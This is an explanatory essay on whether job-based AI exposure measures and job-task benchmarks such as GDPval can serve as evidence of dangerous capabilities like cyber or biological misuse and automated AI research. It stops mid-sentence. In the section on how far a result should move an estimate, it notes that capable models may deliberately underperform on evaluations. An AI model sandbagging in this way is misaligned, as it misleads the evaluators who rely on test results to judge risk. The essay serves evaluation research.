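# Can occupational task-exposure measures serve as evidence about dangerous AI capabilities?

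## What do job-based measures record, and what would make them evidence of danger?

Occupational task-exposure measures are estimates of how much paid work AI can do or help with. Economists produce them by splitting jobs into tasks and judging, observing or testing what AI can do with each one. The results inform debates about wages, hiring and unemployment. Other researchers, at AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits, study whether a model has abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as acting alone for long stretches, automating AI research, or helping someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon.

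Job-based measures and research on dangerous AI capabilities cover some of the same activities. Finding a security hole in a company's network is paid work, and so is running a machine-learning experiment. Job-based measures also cover most of the labor market, so a rise in them could be a warning. Whether it is one depends on what the measures record and how often a model that posed no such danger would also score high.

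### How O*NET describes a job

Most of this research uses O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used O*NET data. The August 2026 release has data from workers or occupational experts on 912 occupations, according to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026).

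O*NET's *Penetration Testers* lists 22 core tasks for penetration testers, the security specialists whom organizations hire to break into their own systems. One task is to test security by trying to get into networks, web applications or computers, and another is to document what the test found. O*NET describes each task in a sentence called a task statement. Its *Task Statements* contains 18,838 of them, each belonging to a single occupation. A task counts as core if at least 67% of the workers surveyed call it relevant to their job and they rate its importance at an average of 3 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5. All other tasks are supplemental.

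The published importance scores run from 0 to 100. O*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* gives the conversion:

S = (O − L) / (H − L) × 100

Here O is the average rating, L the lowest possible rating and H the highest, so an average rating of 3 becomes a score of 50. For penetration testers, documenting the findings scores 96, or an average rating of about 4.8, and trying to gain access scores 84, or about 4.4. Preparing presentations on threat intelligence scores lowest among the core tasks, at 58.

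Workers rate how important, relevant and frequent a task is, but nobody rates how hard it is. O*NET does have a scale for the level of a *skill* that a job requires: lawyers need speaking at level 70 and paralegals at 54, though speaking matters in both jobs. It has no such scale for tasks. The statement about gaining access therefore covers both an unpatched web server and a well-defended bank, and the difference in difficulty between them is most of what someone worried about cyberattacks needs to know.

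O*NET also groups tasks under broader headings so that jobs can be compared. Its *DWA Reference* lists 2,087 detailed work activities, each spanning several task statements. These are grouped under 332 intermediate activities, which are grouped under 41 general ones. Each broader level makes occupations easier to compare but removes detail that a risk assessor would want. O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* lists the detailed activity "Analyze security of systems, network, or data" for penetration testers, a phrase that could describe an auditor's work as well as an intruder's. In a review of the database's strengths and limits, the sociologist Michael Handel found its underlying concepts and item wording often vague or overly complex. He also found that its items correlate sensibly with wages, and he expected researchers on work to keep using it for that reason (Handel, 2016). That correlation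 supports using O*NET in labor economics, but it has no obvious bearing on weapons or runaway software.

### Rated exposure, observed use and tested performance

Researchers attach AI to these task lists in three ways.

One kind of job-based measure, the exposure score, rates tasks without having a model attempt them. In the best-known version, people or a language model judge whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a task takes. Putka and colleagues describe two other approaches. Felten, Raj and Seamans had crowd workers link ten AI applications, such as speech recognition, to 52 human abilities, and Webb counted how often the verb-noun pairs in a task statement also appear in the titles of AI patents. All these researchers wanted to know which occupations AI might change, so that economists could ask who holds those jobs and what they earn. Felten's team took no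 position on whether AI would replace the workers or help them.

Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, object that exposure measures assess whether automating a task is feasible and ignore the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that decide whether and how fast anyone does it. This omission is a serious gap when forecasting employment, but it is closer to an advantage when judging danger, because a risk assessor wants to know what a model *could* do. The problem with using exposure scores as evidence of danger is that they record someone's opinion about feasibility and don't require any model to perform the task.

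Observed exposure is measured from usage records. Handa and colleagues sorted millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude into O*NET tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues did something similar with Microsoft's Copilot, separating what the user was trying to accomplish from what the AI did. Such studies show which parts of their work people already bring to AI, though Putka and colleagues warn that chat applications cover only a narrow range of the ways people can use it. For risk assessment, a low count for some activity can also reflect who was using the product and what its safeguards allowed, because people with harmful aims may avoid a monitored service and its operator may block them.

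Tested performance is the most direct of the three. In a job-task benchmark, models carry out work drawn from real occupations and graders judge its quality. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, compares models' work products with those of experienced professionals. Some measures fit more than one category. Appel and colleagues at Anthropic, for instance, weighted success rates from Claude conversations by the share of a worker's time that each task fills, which combines observed use with a kind of performance.

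Nobody designed these measures to detect danger. They could still help detect it, but someone has to show that what they measure is connected to danger.

### Dangerous capabilities and the tests people build for them

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm. A model can have such an ability even if it would not use it unprompted and no one ever asks it to.

Four such abilities are at issue. Long autonomous action means pursuing a goal, unchecked, through many steps that would take a skilled person hours or days, so an error or a malicious instruction can affect many steps before anyone notices. Automating AI research means doing the work that produces better models, which could bring every other capability sooner and leave less time to prepare. Cyber misuse is help with breaking into, disabling or stealing from computer systems. Biological misuse is help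 with obtaining, making or releasing a pathogen or toxin. The danger in both kinds of misuse depends heavily on uplift, meaning how much faster or better a person works with the model than without it, and a model provides little uplift by repeating facts that anyone can find in a textbook.

A purpose-built capability evaluation tests whether a model has one particular dangerous capability. The designer usually starts from the harm, identifies the steps that would lead to it, and writes tasks to test those steps. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared the tests that eight AI companies reported for models current in late 2025. OpenAI gave GPT-5 questions that followed five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release, and added laboratory troubleshooting problems that draw on hands-on experience. Anthropic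 tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 23 private hacking challenges and on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five problems from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with expert scores for comparison. Five of the eight companies reported no tests of autonomous AI research.

Much of the effort goes into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Anthropic gave the model a terminal, a code editor and standard penetration-testing tools for the cyber tests. For the biological tests, it included "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The company then compared the results with levels it had set for ruling a danger in or out, to judge whether the model had reached the capability thresholds at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards.

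There is no sharp line between danger evaluations and job-task benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI both checked AI research ability partly with SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary programming work using real repairs to open-source software. Such a test becomes part of a danger evaluation when its users want to draw inferences about danger from the results, and those inferences can be good or bad whatever the test's origins.

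### How far a result should move an estimate

Suppose a model does well on a job-based test. How much should that raise anyone's estimate that the model has some dangerous capability? Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model has the capability, divided by its probability if the model lacks the capability. If capable and incapable models reach a high score equally often, the ratio is 1 and the score is not evidence either way.

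The numbers below are invented. They describe two tests that capable models pass equally often but incapable models pass at different rates. The last two rows start from an estimated 20% chance that the model is capable, which is odds of 1 to 4.

| | Easy to pass without the capability | Hard to pass without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models that pass | 90% | 90% |
| Incapable models that pass | 60% | 10% |
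| A pass multiplies the odds by | 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5 | 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 |
| A failure multiplies the odds by | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11 |
| 20% becomes, after a pass | 27% | 69% |
| 20% becomes, after a failure | 6% | 3% |

Passing the easy test is only weak evidence that a model has the capability, because incapable models often pass it too. Failing it is strong evidence that a model lacks the capability, nearly as strong as failing the hard test, because this inference depends chiefly on capable models seldom failing, and they fail both tests equally rarely. A job-based test could therefore be useless for proving danger but still useful for ruling it out in weak models.

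How much reassurance a failure on the easy test provides depends on the 90% in the top row. Capable models fail when evaluators give them poor tools, or when the models refuse the task or deliberately underperform. If only 65% of capable models pass the easy test for these reasons, a failure multiplies the odds by 0.35 / 0.40, or 0.875, and lowers the 20% estimate only to 18%. The failure then provides little reassurance, though the tasks and grading are unchanged. This is why evaluators who want to rule out a capability put so much effort into elicitation.

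Combining results from many weak tests adds less evidence than it might seem to. Ten passes that each multiply the odds of a dangerous capability by 1.5 would together multiply them by 58 only if, among models without that capability, passing one test did not make passing the next more likely. Job tasks rarely meet this condition. A model that writes a good audit report will probably write a good policy memo too, so the second success adds little to the first.

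Estimating the real pass rates requires some models known to have the capability and others known to lack it. For the most serious capabilities, assessors may have few or no models known to have them, so in practice people have to argue about likelihood ratios indirectly, by examining the test.

### Coverage, responsiveness and specificity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what it is said to measure. Whether job-based scores are valid measures of dangerous capabilities depends mostly on coverage (whether the measure's content includes the ability), responsiveness (whether the score changes when the ability does) and specificity (whether the score stays the same when only something else changes).

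Penetration testing is about as favorable a case for coverage as O*NET offers, because the job is to attack systems with permission. Even so, only four of its 22 core tasks plainly involve attacking a system, and they account for 19% of the list's total importance. Eleven tasks, accounting for 51%, consist mainly of gathering information, writing or talking: audit reports, presentations, policy updates, keeping up with hacking trends. A model that did these eleven perfectly but could not break into anything would still earn an importance-weighted score of about one half. Biological attack is a harder case, since no lawful occupation consists of it and an assessor would have to assemble the relevant steps from several laboratory jobs. Long autonomous action raises another difficulty. Putka and colleagues point out that adding up task scores can miss how tasks depend on one another and the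 order in which they must happen. A model might manage every task on a list separately and still fail to carry them out as a connected sequence.

Rated exposure looks weakest on responsiveness. Each score is for an occupation, and "AI" often means a whole class of systems, so two models of very different ability can share one score. Raters can score the occupations again as AI improves, as would happen with the indices that Putka and colleagues propose for O*NET. Several language models would rate each occupation, perhaps after reading a white paper on the current state of AI. These scores will rise when the white paper reports progress, but they are based on what the raters already believed about capabilities, so they cannot serve as an independent check on those beliefs. A test that models take themselves avoids this problem if it is hard enough that the best models do not all score near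 the top.

Specificity fails most visibly in usage data. If an employer buys subscriptions for its whole staff, observed exposure rises even though the model hasn't changed. Tested performance can also rise when models learn to produce tidier documents and graders reward the tidiness. In the table's terms, every such influence helps incapable models pass, which moves the value of a pass toward 1.

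Psychologists have a standard check for this, which Campbell and Fiske set out in 1959 and Putka and colleagues recommend for the O*NET indices. Measures of the same thing taken by different methods should correlate strongly, and more strongly than measures of different things taken by the same method. By this standard, a job-based score for security work should correlate more strongly with purpose-built hacking tests than with job-based scores for, say, bookkeeping. If it correlates just as strongly with the bookkeeping scores, it is measuring something broader than the ability to break into a network.

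## How is an exposure score built, and how far can it be trusted?

Most recent exposure scores borrow from the method in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study of how much of the US labor market large language models could affect. In the title, the first "GPT" is the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and the second is "general-purpose technology", economists' term for an invention, such as the steam engine, that spreads through the whole economy. Three of the study's four researchers worked at OpenAI. The scores have remained in use longer than the models they described, and *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the AI company Cohere, calls them a central input to the debate over the future of work.

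### The halving test

A person or a language model first reads an O*NET task statement and imagines a worker of average skill in that job, with a laptop and access to OpenAI's most powerful language model. The rater then judges whether that access would cut the time the task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that the worker had used a model. The instructions described an early-2023 model, which could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless the worker typed it in.

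| Label | The rater's judgment | Example in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model would not halve the time, or would lower the quality | Adjusting, cleaning or repairing equipment to fix defects |
| E1 | The model alone, in a chat window, would halve the time | Applying theoretical expertise to create or apply new technology (computer research scientists) |
| E2 | The model alone would not, but software built on top of it could | Negotiating purchases or contracts |

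A fourth label, E3, marked tasks that needed the ability to handle images. The researchers counted it together with E2.

The E1 example shows the risk of reading these labels as evidence about automated AI research. The reasons given in the instructions are that a model picks up theoretical expertise in training and that a worker can type in the principles to be adapted. The label records a guess that a scientist with a chatbot would finish the task in half the time. It doesn't imply that a model could do a research scientist's work, which no model could in early 2023.

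Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could easily understand it, and they expected the real savings to be smaller than the ratings implied. Experiments published by 2025 suggest they were right. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found productivity gains of about 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, although more than 70% of the experimental studies used simple, well-defined tasks. Meeting the threshold means halving the time a task takes, which raises output per hour by 100%. If the reported gains measure output per hour, a typical task in these experiments would have fallen short of the threshold. Newer models presumably help more, but the 2023 labels were guesses about older models.

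### From labels to a score

Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks, of which three are E1, four are E2 and three are E0. Its exposure score is

score = (number of E1 tasks + w × number of E2 tasks) / number of tasks

where w is the credit given to a task that needs extra software. Eloundou and colleagues report three versions, named after Greek letters.

| Version | Credit for E2 (w) | Score in the example |
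|---|---|---|
| α (alpha) | 0 | 3 / 10 = 0.3 |
| β (beta) | 0.5 | (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5 |
| ζ (zeta) | 1 | (3 + 4) / 10 = 0.7 |

"GPTs are GPTs" uses α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound. Its main results use β, which gives half credit to tasks that need additional software, because someone would have to invest in building it. The actual calculation also usually gives core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones.

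The paper's best-known findings are that about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected. Both figures use β and depend heavily on w. In the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed is 3% if only the language model counts, and up to 49% if all the possible software counts too.

Very different jobs can also have the same β score. A job with five E1 tasks and five E0 tasks scores 0.5, and so does a job with ten E2 tasks. Raters believe that an existing model can greatly speed up half the work in the first job, but none of the work in the second until someone writes more software. An economist planning for the next decade may reasonably want to count both. Someone deciding whether a particular model is dangerous needs to distinguish between them, and the published average doesn't show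 the difference.

### People and models as raters

Eloundou and colleagues collected one set of labels from people and another from GPT-4. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They knew the models well, but they came from a narrow range of occupations and mostly could not see which occupations an activity belonged to. The researchers adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its answers closer to a sample of the human labels, then had it label every task.

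Humans and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1, but the label was rare. Humans gave it to 15% of tasks and GPT-4 to 14%. Random labelling at these rates would produce about 75% agreement (0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86), nearly all of it on tasks that neither labelled E1. The correlation between the two sets of labels was only 0.22. The published figures imply that both chose E1 for about 5% of tasks, so GPT-4 also gave E1 to roughly one in three of the tasks that humans had labelled E1.

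The raters agreed more on the looser question of whether a model could halve the time with *any* amount of extra software (correlation 0.65). Averaging over a whole occupation also smoothed out many of the differences. But the raters agreed least on E1, the label a risk assessor would care about most because it is the only one about what the model can do by itself.

When extra software counted in full, the human raters found 15 occupations in which every task was exposed, and GPT-4 found 86. GPT-4 also rated mathematicians 100% exposed to the language model alone. Because that score was already at its maximum in 2023, it could not rise however much models improved at mathematics.

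Using a language model as the rater adds some instability. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) asked models to label tasks with no supporting material. More than 20% of the labels changed when they raised only the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1. Eloundou and colleagues had already warned that GPT-4's labels were sensitive to the wording of the instructions, the order of the prompt and the choice of examples, and they advised against treating any one set of labels as the truth.

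### What a halved task leaves open

The halving test assumes that a competent worker is present throughout. The worker decides what to ask for, checks the result and takes over when the model fails. A little algebra shows how much failure this arrangement can absorb. Let T be the time the task takes without the model, c the time spent prompting and checking, and p the chance that the output is good enough to use. If it isn't, the worker starts again from scratch. The average time with the model is then

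c + (1 − p) × T

which is at most half of T whenever p is at least 1/2 + c/T. If prompting and checking take a tenth of the original time, a model that succeeds 60% of the time passes the test. Now take away the worker and give the model ten such tasks in a row, each of which depends on the one before. If failures are independent, it will get through all ten about 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the tenth power). So a model could earn an E1 on every task in a job and still almost never complete the job alone.

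Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks depend on earlier ones, and write that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of tasks misrepresents how people work.

The imagined worker's average skill also matters because a common fear about biological misuse is that a model will help someone who could not otherwise do the work. The halving test is about how much faster a model makes someone who can already do it. A model might save a trained virologist very little time but get a beginner past the step where beginners usually give up, or it might save the virologist a lot of time and leave the beginner stuck. The score can't distinguish these cases because the question doesn't cover beginners.

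Physical work causes a related problem. A task is rated E0 if more than half of it needs hands, which is reasonable for judging whether a chatbot will save a technician time. But a model can still talk a person through a laboratory procedure that the person carries out by hand. In the 2023 data, occupations that rely heavily on science skills had lower exposure, other skills being equal, and occupations that rely on programming had higher exposure. The lower exposure of science-heavy occupations doesn't show that language models posed little biological risk.

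### One task statement, several activities

The compound-task problem arises because O*NET often combines several activities in one task statement, which then gets a single exposure label. For example, one task for acute care nurses is to set up, operate or monitor invasive equipment such as ventilators and catheters. AI might help a good deal with monitoring but hardly at all with inserting a tube.

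The halving test decides such cases by the time saved. If paperwork takes 40% of a task and AI eliminates it entirely, the task still takes 60% as long as before and its label is E0. The opposite error is also possible, and it is worse for judging danger. Suppose, for illustration, that in the penetration tester's task of trying to get into a network, scanning machines and keeping records take 60% of the time and finding a way in takes 40%. A model that does all the scanning and record-keeping cuts the total time by more than half, so the task counts as exposed even if the model contributes nothing to the break-in.

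The problem is common enough to show up in usage data. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (*Who Counts as Exposed?*, 2026) compared new exposure labels with records of what people use Claude for. Of 1,288 tasks with recorded use, one version of their index rated 304 as E0 and another rated 159 that way. Most of these tasks involve some drafting or documentation, but workers spend most of their time on other parts of the task. The people using Claude for them were evidently getting some help, but not enough to halve the total time.

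One proposed remedy is to rate O*NET's detailed work activities instead of whole tasks. The nurses' statement has two of them, operating medical instruments and preparing equipment for use, and raters can label each separately before combining the results. Eloundou and colleagues collected most of their human labels this way, but ran into the problem that one label may have to cover different kinds of work. Casino cashiers and online merchants, for example, share the activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions", but the cashier does it in person with cash and the merchant does it entirely on a computer. Some tasks also have no detailed activity attached, and the activities give no more information about difficulty than the task statements do.

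Mouchel and colleagues instead had the rating model break each task into two to five subtasks, rate each one, and label the whole task according to the subtask that takes up most of the worker's time. This method accounts for the occupation, so the cashier and the merchant can get different labels. It also prevents a small, easily automated subtask from determining the label. But the subtask that takes the most time may not be the one that keeps a person from causing serious harm. A risk assessor would do better to keep the subtask labels and look for the subtask that most people cannot manage without help.

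### Remeasuring exposure in 2026

Lund and colleagues object more to how people have used the 2023 scores than to the scores themselves. A static score describes particular AI systems, measured against one list of occupations at one moment. These limits compound when analysts apply the scores to later years and other countries. Researchers have responded with scores that are updated over time or based on benchmarks. They have also combined several measures, described tasks in more detail, developed measures centered on workers, and used data on actual adoption. The review finds that policy analyses mostly still cite the 2023 scores.

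Some of that newer work tries to base the labels on evidence. Mouchel and colleagues (May 2026) collected about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts. They gave a language model the most relevant passages for each task, along with O*NET survey data on working conditions, such as how much of the job is face-to-face. With this evidence, changing the temperature altered fewer than 1.6% of the labels. Five people also judged which label fit better on 200 tasks where the labels with and without evidence disagreed. The majority favored the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases and the other label in 24.3%.

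The gain in stability is large and easy to verify. The human preference is weaker support because the judges were the researchers and members of their group, and they agreed with one another only moderately. Stable labels can also be consistently wrong. News reports and published studies describe capabilities that somebody has already noticed, so they are little help in judging the danger of a model that a company has just trained and not yet released.

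In a larger follow-up study by the same team, seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, rated all 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks in a recent O*NET release. The instructions now described a 2026 system that can plan, browse the web and use office software. Mouchel and colleagues produced ratings with and without the retrieved evidence and working-conditions data, and with and without a statistical adjustment that fits the scores to observed Claude use. They then counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, varying how much credit they gave to tasks that need extra software or image capabilities.

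| Credit for tasks that need extra software or images | 2023 labels (GPT-4) | 2026 labels, with evidence | 2026 labels, with evidence and fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

The number of exposed workers in the 2023 column rises more than thirteenfold from top to bottom, with no change in any label. The newer index gives more exposed workers than the old one if only the model itself counts, and fewer if future software counts in full. This is because GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in the group that needs extra software or images, while the newer raters put only 12% to 24% there. How much these tasks should count depends on what the index is for, and Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle it.

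The study also found limits to evidence-based labels. Adding the evidence and the other context lowered the average task score from 0.465 to 0.311 and the number of workers above the threshold from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. But it did little to improve the ranking of tasks, and on some tests the ratings made without it ranked them better. All the raters were fairly small models judging what much larger ones can do, which may have made their ratings too cautious.

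### How far the indices agree

Across occupations, the fitted 2026 index has a correlation of 0.853 with the 2023 scores, but some occupations' scores changed a lot. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The overall match also depends on giving half credit to tasks for which the model needs extra software. The rank correlation between the two indices is 0.92 with that credit and 0.54 when only the model's own abilities count.

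Agreement with older measures is less consistent. Eloundou and colleagues tried to predict their scores from wages and earlier indices of exposure to AI, software, robots and routine work. Together, these explained 60–72% of the variation, but some of the individual relationships were weak or negative. The ability-based index from Felten's team mostly showed no relationship once the other measures were in the model, and Frey and Osborne's 2017 automation forecasts had a slightly negative one. The negative relationship reflects a change in expectations. Frey and Osborne thought low-wage routine jobs were most at risk, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that recent measures converge on high-wage jobs.

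The pattern suggests that the newer indices agree mainly that language models matter more for office work than for physical work. This is useful to know, but it adds little about hacking, which is already known to be computer work. The indices disagree about what a model can do without further software, which is much closer to what a capability evaluation is meant to establish.

### Checking scores against use and employment

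A March 2026 Anthropic study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared a forecast of what AI could speed up with what people later used it for, and introduced a measure called observed exposure. A task counts toward this measure only if its 2023 β score is at least 0.5 and people have used Claude for it at work often enough to pass a minimum. Use that automates the task outright gets full weight, and use that assists a worker gets half. The researchers then average across the tasks in each occupation, weighting them by the time they take.

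Before applying the first condition, they checked how well the 2023 labels matched Claude's usage records. Tasks labeled E1 or E2 accounted for 97% of use. That is a good match, since GPT-4 had put only about 55% of tasks in those groups. The labels are much less accurate at finer distinctions. Among tasks that the 2023 scores rate as feasible, Mouchel and colleagues tested how often a task with recorded Claude use scores higher than one without. With the 2023 scores, this happened 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. With the newer ratings, it happened 64–67% of the time.

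Observed exposure is usually far below theoretical exposure. The 2023 scores rate 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations as within reach of language models, but Claude's observed coverage was 33%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to the limits of models, legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks. For example, the 2023 labels mark authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but the researchers found no use of Claude for this task. The gap alone therefore doesn't show what the models couldn't do.

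Observed exposure matched official employment forecasts better than the 2023 scores did. For each additional 10 percentage points of coverage, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 0.6 points less job growth through 2034. The 2023 scores alone showed no relationship with the projections. But part of the better match comes from who uses Claude. Computer and mathematical workers are 3.4% of US employment but produce 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer product (*Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut, 2026). When Yin and Ogut reweighted the measure to match the actual workforce, its link to the job projections shrank by 45%.

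In a separate analysis of employment since 2022, Yin and Ogut changed only the source of the usage data. Switching from Claude's consumer product to its business product reversed the sign of the estimated effect on employment. The two products run on the same family of models, so Yin and Ogut attribute the reversal to the difference in customers. This is a clear example of the poor specificity of usage data, which depend on who uses a model as well as on what it can do.

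Employment data give exposure scores modest support at best. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. The rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations appeared to have dropped by 14%, but the result was barely statistically significant.

Older forecasts can be checked against a longer record. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, revisits Frey and Osborne's predictions, which classed about 47% of US jobs as at high risk of automation. It matches 70 occupations to employment data for 2019 to 2024. Average employment grew by 8% in low-risk occupations and fell by 3% in high-risk ones, so the predictions were broadly right about direction, but it fell by 6% in moderate-risk occupations, more than in the high-risk group.

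Much of that reversal comes from fashion and other models, a high-risk occupation where employment grew by 131%, the largest rise in any group. Without it, the high-risk average would be about −6%, level with the moderate group. The largest fall, 51% for telemarketers, was also in the high-risk group. Broady and colleagues also looked at occupations where Microsoft's Copilot seemed most applicable, and employment there grew by about 4%. They present all these findings as descriptive, since the pandemic fell in the middle of the period and many other things changed too. They did not test the 2023 scores of Eloundou's team.

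For labor economists, these results are mixed but don't discredit the scores. Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact. They declined to predict when firms would adopt AI, or whether it would help workers or replace them, so flat unemployment doesn't refute them. Within months of ChatGPT's release, they had identified tasks where language models might matter, and most of the Claude use recorded later involved those tasks. Their scores also separate physical from non-physical work fairly well, and are a reasonable guide for a ministry deciding which occupations to survey first.

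The case for using the scores as evidence about danger is far weaker. The labels come from opinions about a kind of model that is long out of date, and the raters disagreed most about what the model could do by itself. Even if the scores predicted employment perfectly, that would be weak evidence about danger, because firms can change how many people they employ in response to a tool that only works under supervision. Eloundou and colleagues cautioned that theory and practice might diverge on complex, open-ended work. They called for research into what the best models can actually do on workers' activities, which means giving models the tasks and grading what they produce.

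## How well do models do when they are tested on real job tasks?

OpenAI began testing models on real job tasks on a large scale in 2025. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) gave seven models work that experienced professionals had drawn from their own jobs. Other professionals then compared the models' output with a human expert's version of the same work. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP) because the researchers chose jobs from the sectors that contribute most to it.

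### How GDPval works

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify every O*NET task as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its task list, weighted by each task's relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

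Total wages are average pay multiplied by the number of workers, so the method favors large occupations. A small specialty such as penetration testing has little chance of being selected, even if it matters more to a risk assessor than any of the 44 occupations that were.

The professionals who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. Each task consists of a request, often with files to work from, and the deliverable a professional produced, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a design file. The writers matched their requests to O*NET tasks so that the set would cover most of the work in each occupation. An average task takes an expert about seven hours, and the longest take weeks. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from a "gold" subset of 220. That subset has five tasks per occupation, too few to support a conclusion about any single job.

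An expert in the occupation was shown the request, the files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The graders could sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's deliverables occasionally included its name.

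Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model in the 2025 results. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude did best on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. OpenAI's own models improved at a roughly steady rate from one release to the next.

### How much noise and polish affect the score

Two human experts judging the same work agreed only 71% of the time, and a short calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose that one deliverable in each pair really is better, that there are no ties, and that graders make mistakes independently. If a grader picks the better one with probability q, two graders agree with probability

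q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.71 when q is about 0.82. A model whose work was always worse than the expert's would then still win about 18% of comparisons, and a model whose work was always better would win only about 82%. Real graders can declare ties, and some of their disagreement is surely a matter of taste. But noise of this kind pulls every score toward the middle, so it flatters weak models and understates strong ones.

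GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting faults. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its work carefully and view its files as images before submitting them. The black squares disappeared, the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

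Clients care whether a report is readable, so the higher score is a fair measure of the model's value at work. But the model's knowledge of law or accounting did not change, so the original score would have misled anyone using GDPval to estimate such deeper abilities. The gain also shows how much elicitation can affect scores.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that, in the scenarios they analyzed, an expert could save time and money by trying a model, reviewing its output, and doing the work by hand if several attempts failed. The halving test assumes the same arrangement, but this estimate takes the model's chance of success from graded work rather than a rater's guess.

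By early 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on GDPval, and Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, thought Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better still. Epoch counted these results against the benchmark because AI's actual economic effects remained muted. But slow adoption could explain the muted effects even if the models are able. Patwardhan and colleagues had pointed out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they built GDPval to measure ability before adoption catches up. The benchmark may instead have left out the hard parts of the job, and the economic data alone can't separate these explanations.

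### Do benchmark gains predict use?

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), a December report by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, reports that larger gains on GDPval go together with faster growth in business customers' use of the company's most capable reasoning models.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly requests to frontier reasoning models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between April 20 and November 22, while requests to all models grew 1.4-fold. Across 19 kinds of department, such as engineering and sales, Mokski and Sarkar found that the share of requests going to the most capable models tended to grow faster where GPT-5.6, released in July, had improved more on GDPval (a correlation of 0.34).

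A correlation of 0.34 means that benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments (0.34 squared). With only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are also compatible with no relationship. Mokski and Sarkar conclude that benchmarks may help to forecast usage but miss some of what drives it.

The finding modestly supports GDPval as a measure of something customers notice, since departments did not ignore the gains entirely. But customers choose a model for price, speed and habit as well as ability, so even a strong correlation would have been better evidence about demand than about the upper limit of what a model can do.

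### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, a month after GDPval appeared, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published a test of real work with a very different result. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave 240 whole freelance projects to AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take many steps on their own. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects.

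Most of the projects came from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project includes the brief, the files needed to do the job, and the professional's finished work. One project was to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different center stone, plus realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Another was to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some projects were very large, which raised the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

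Human evaluators compared the agent's deliverable with the professional's and chose one of three verdicts:

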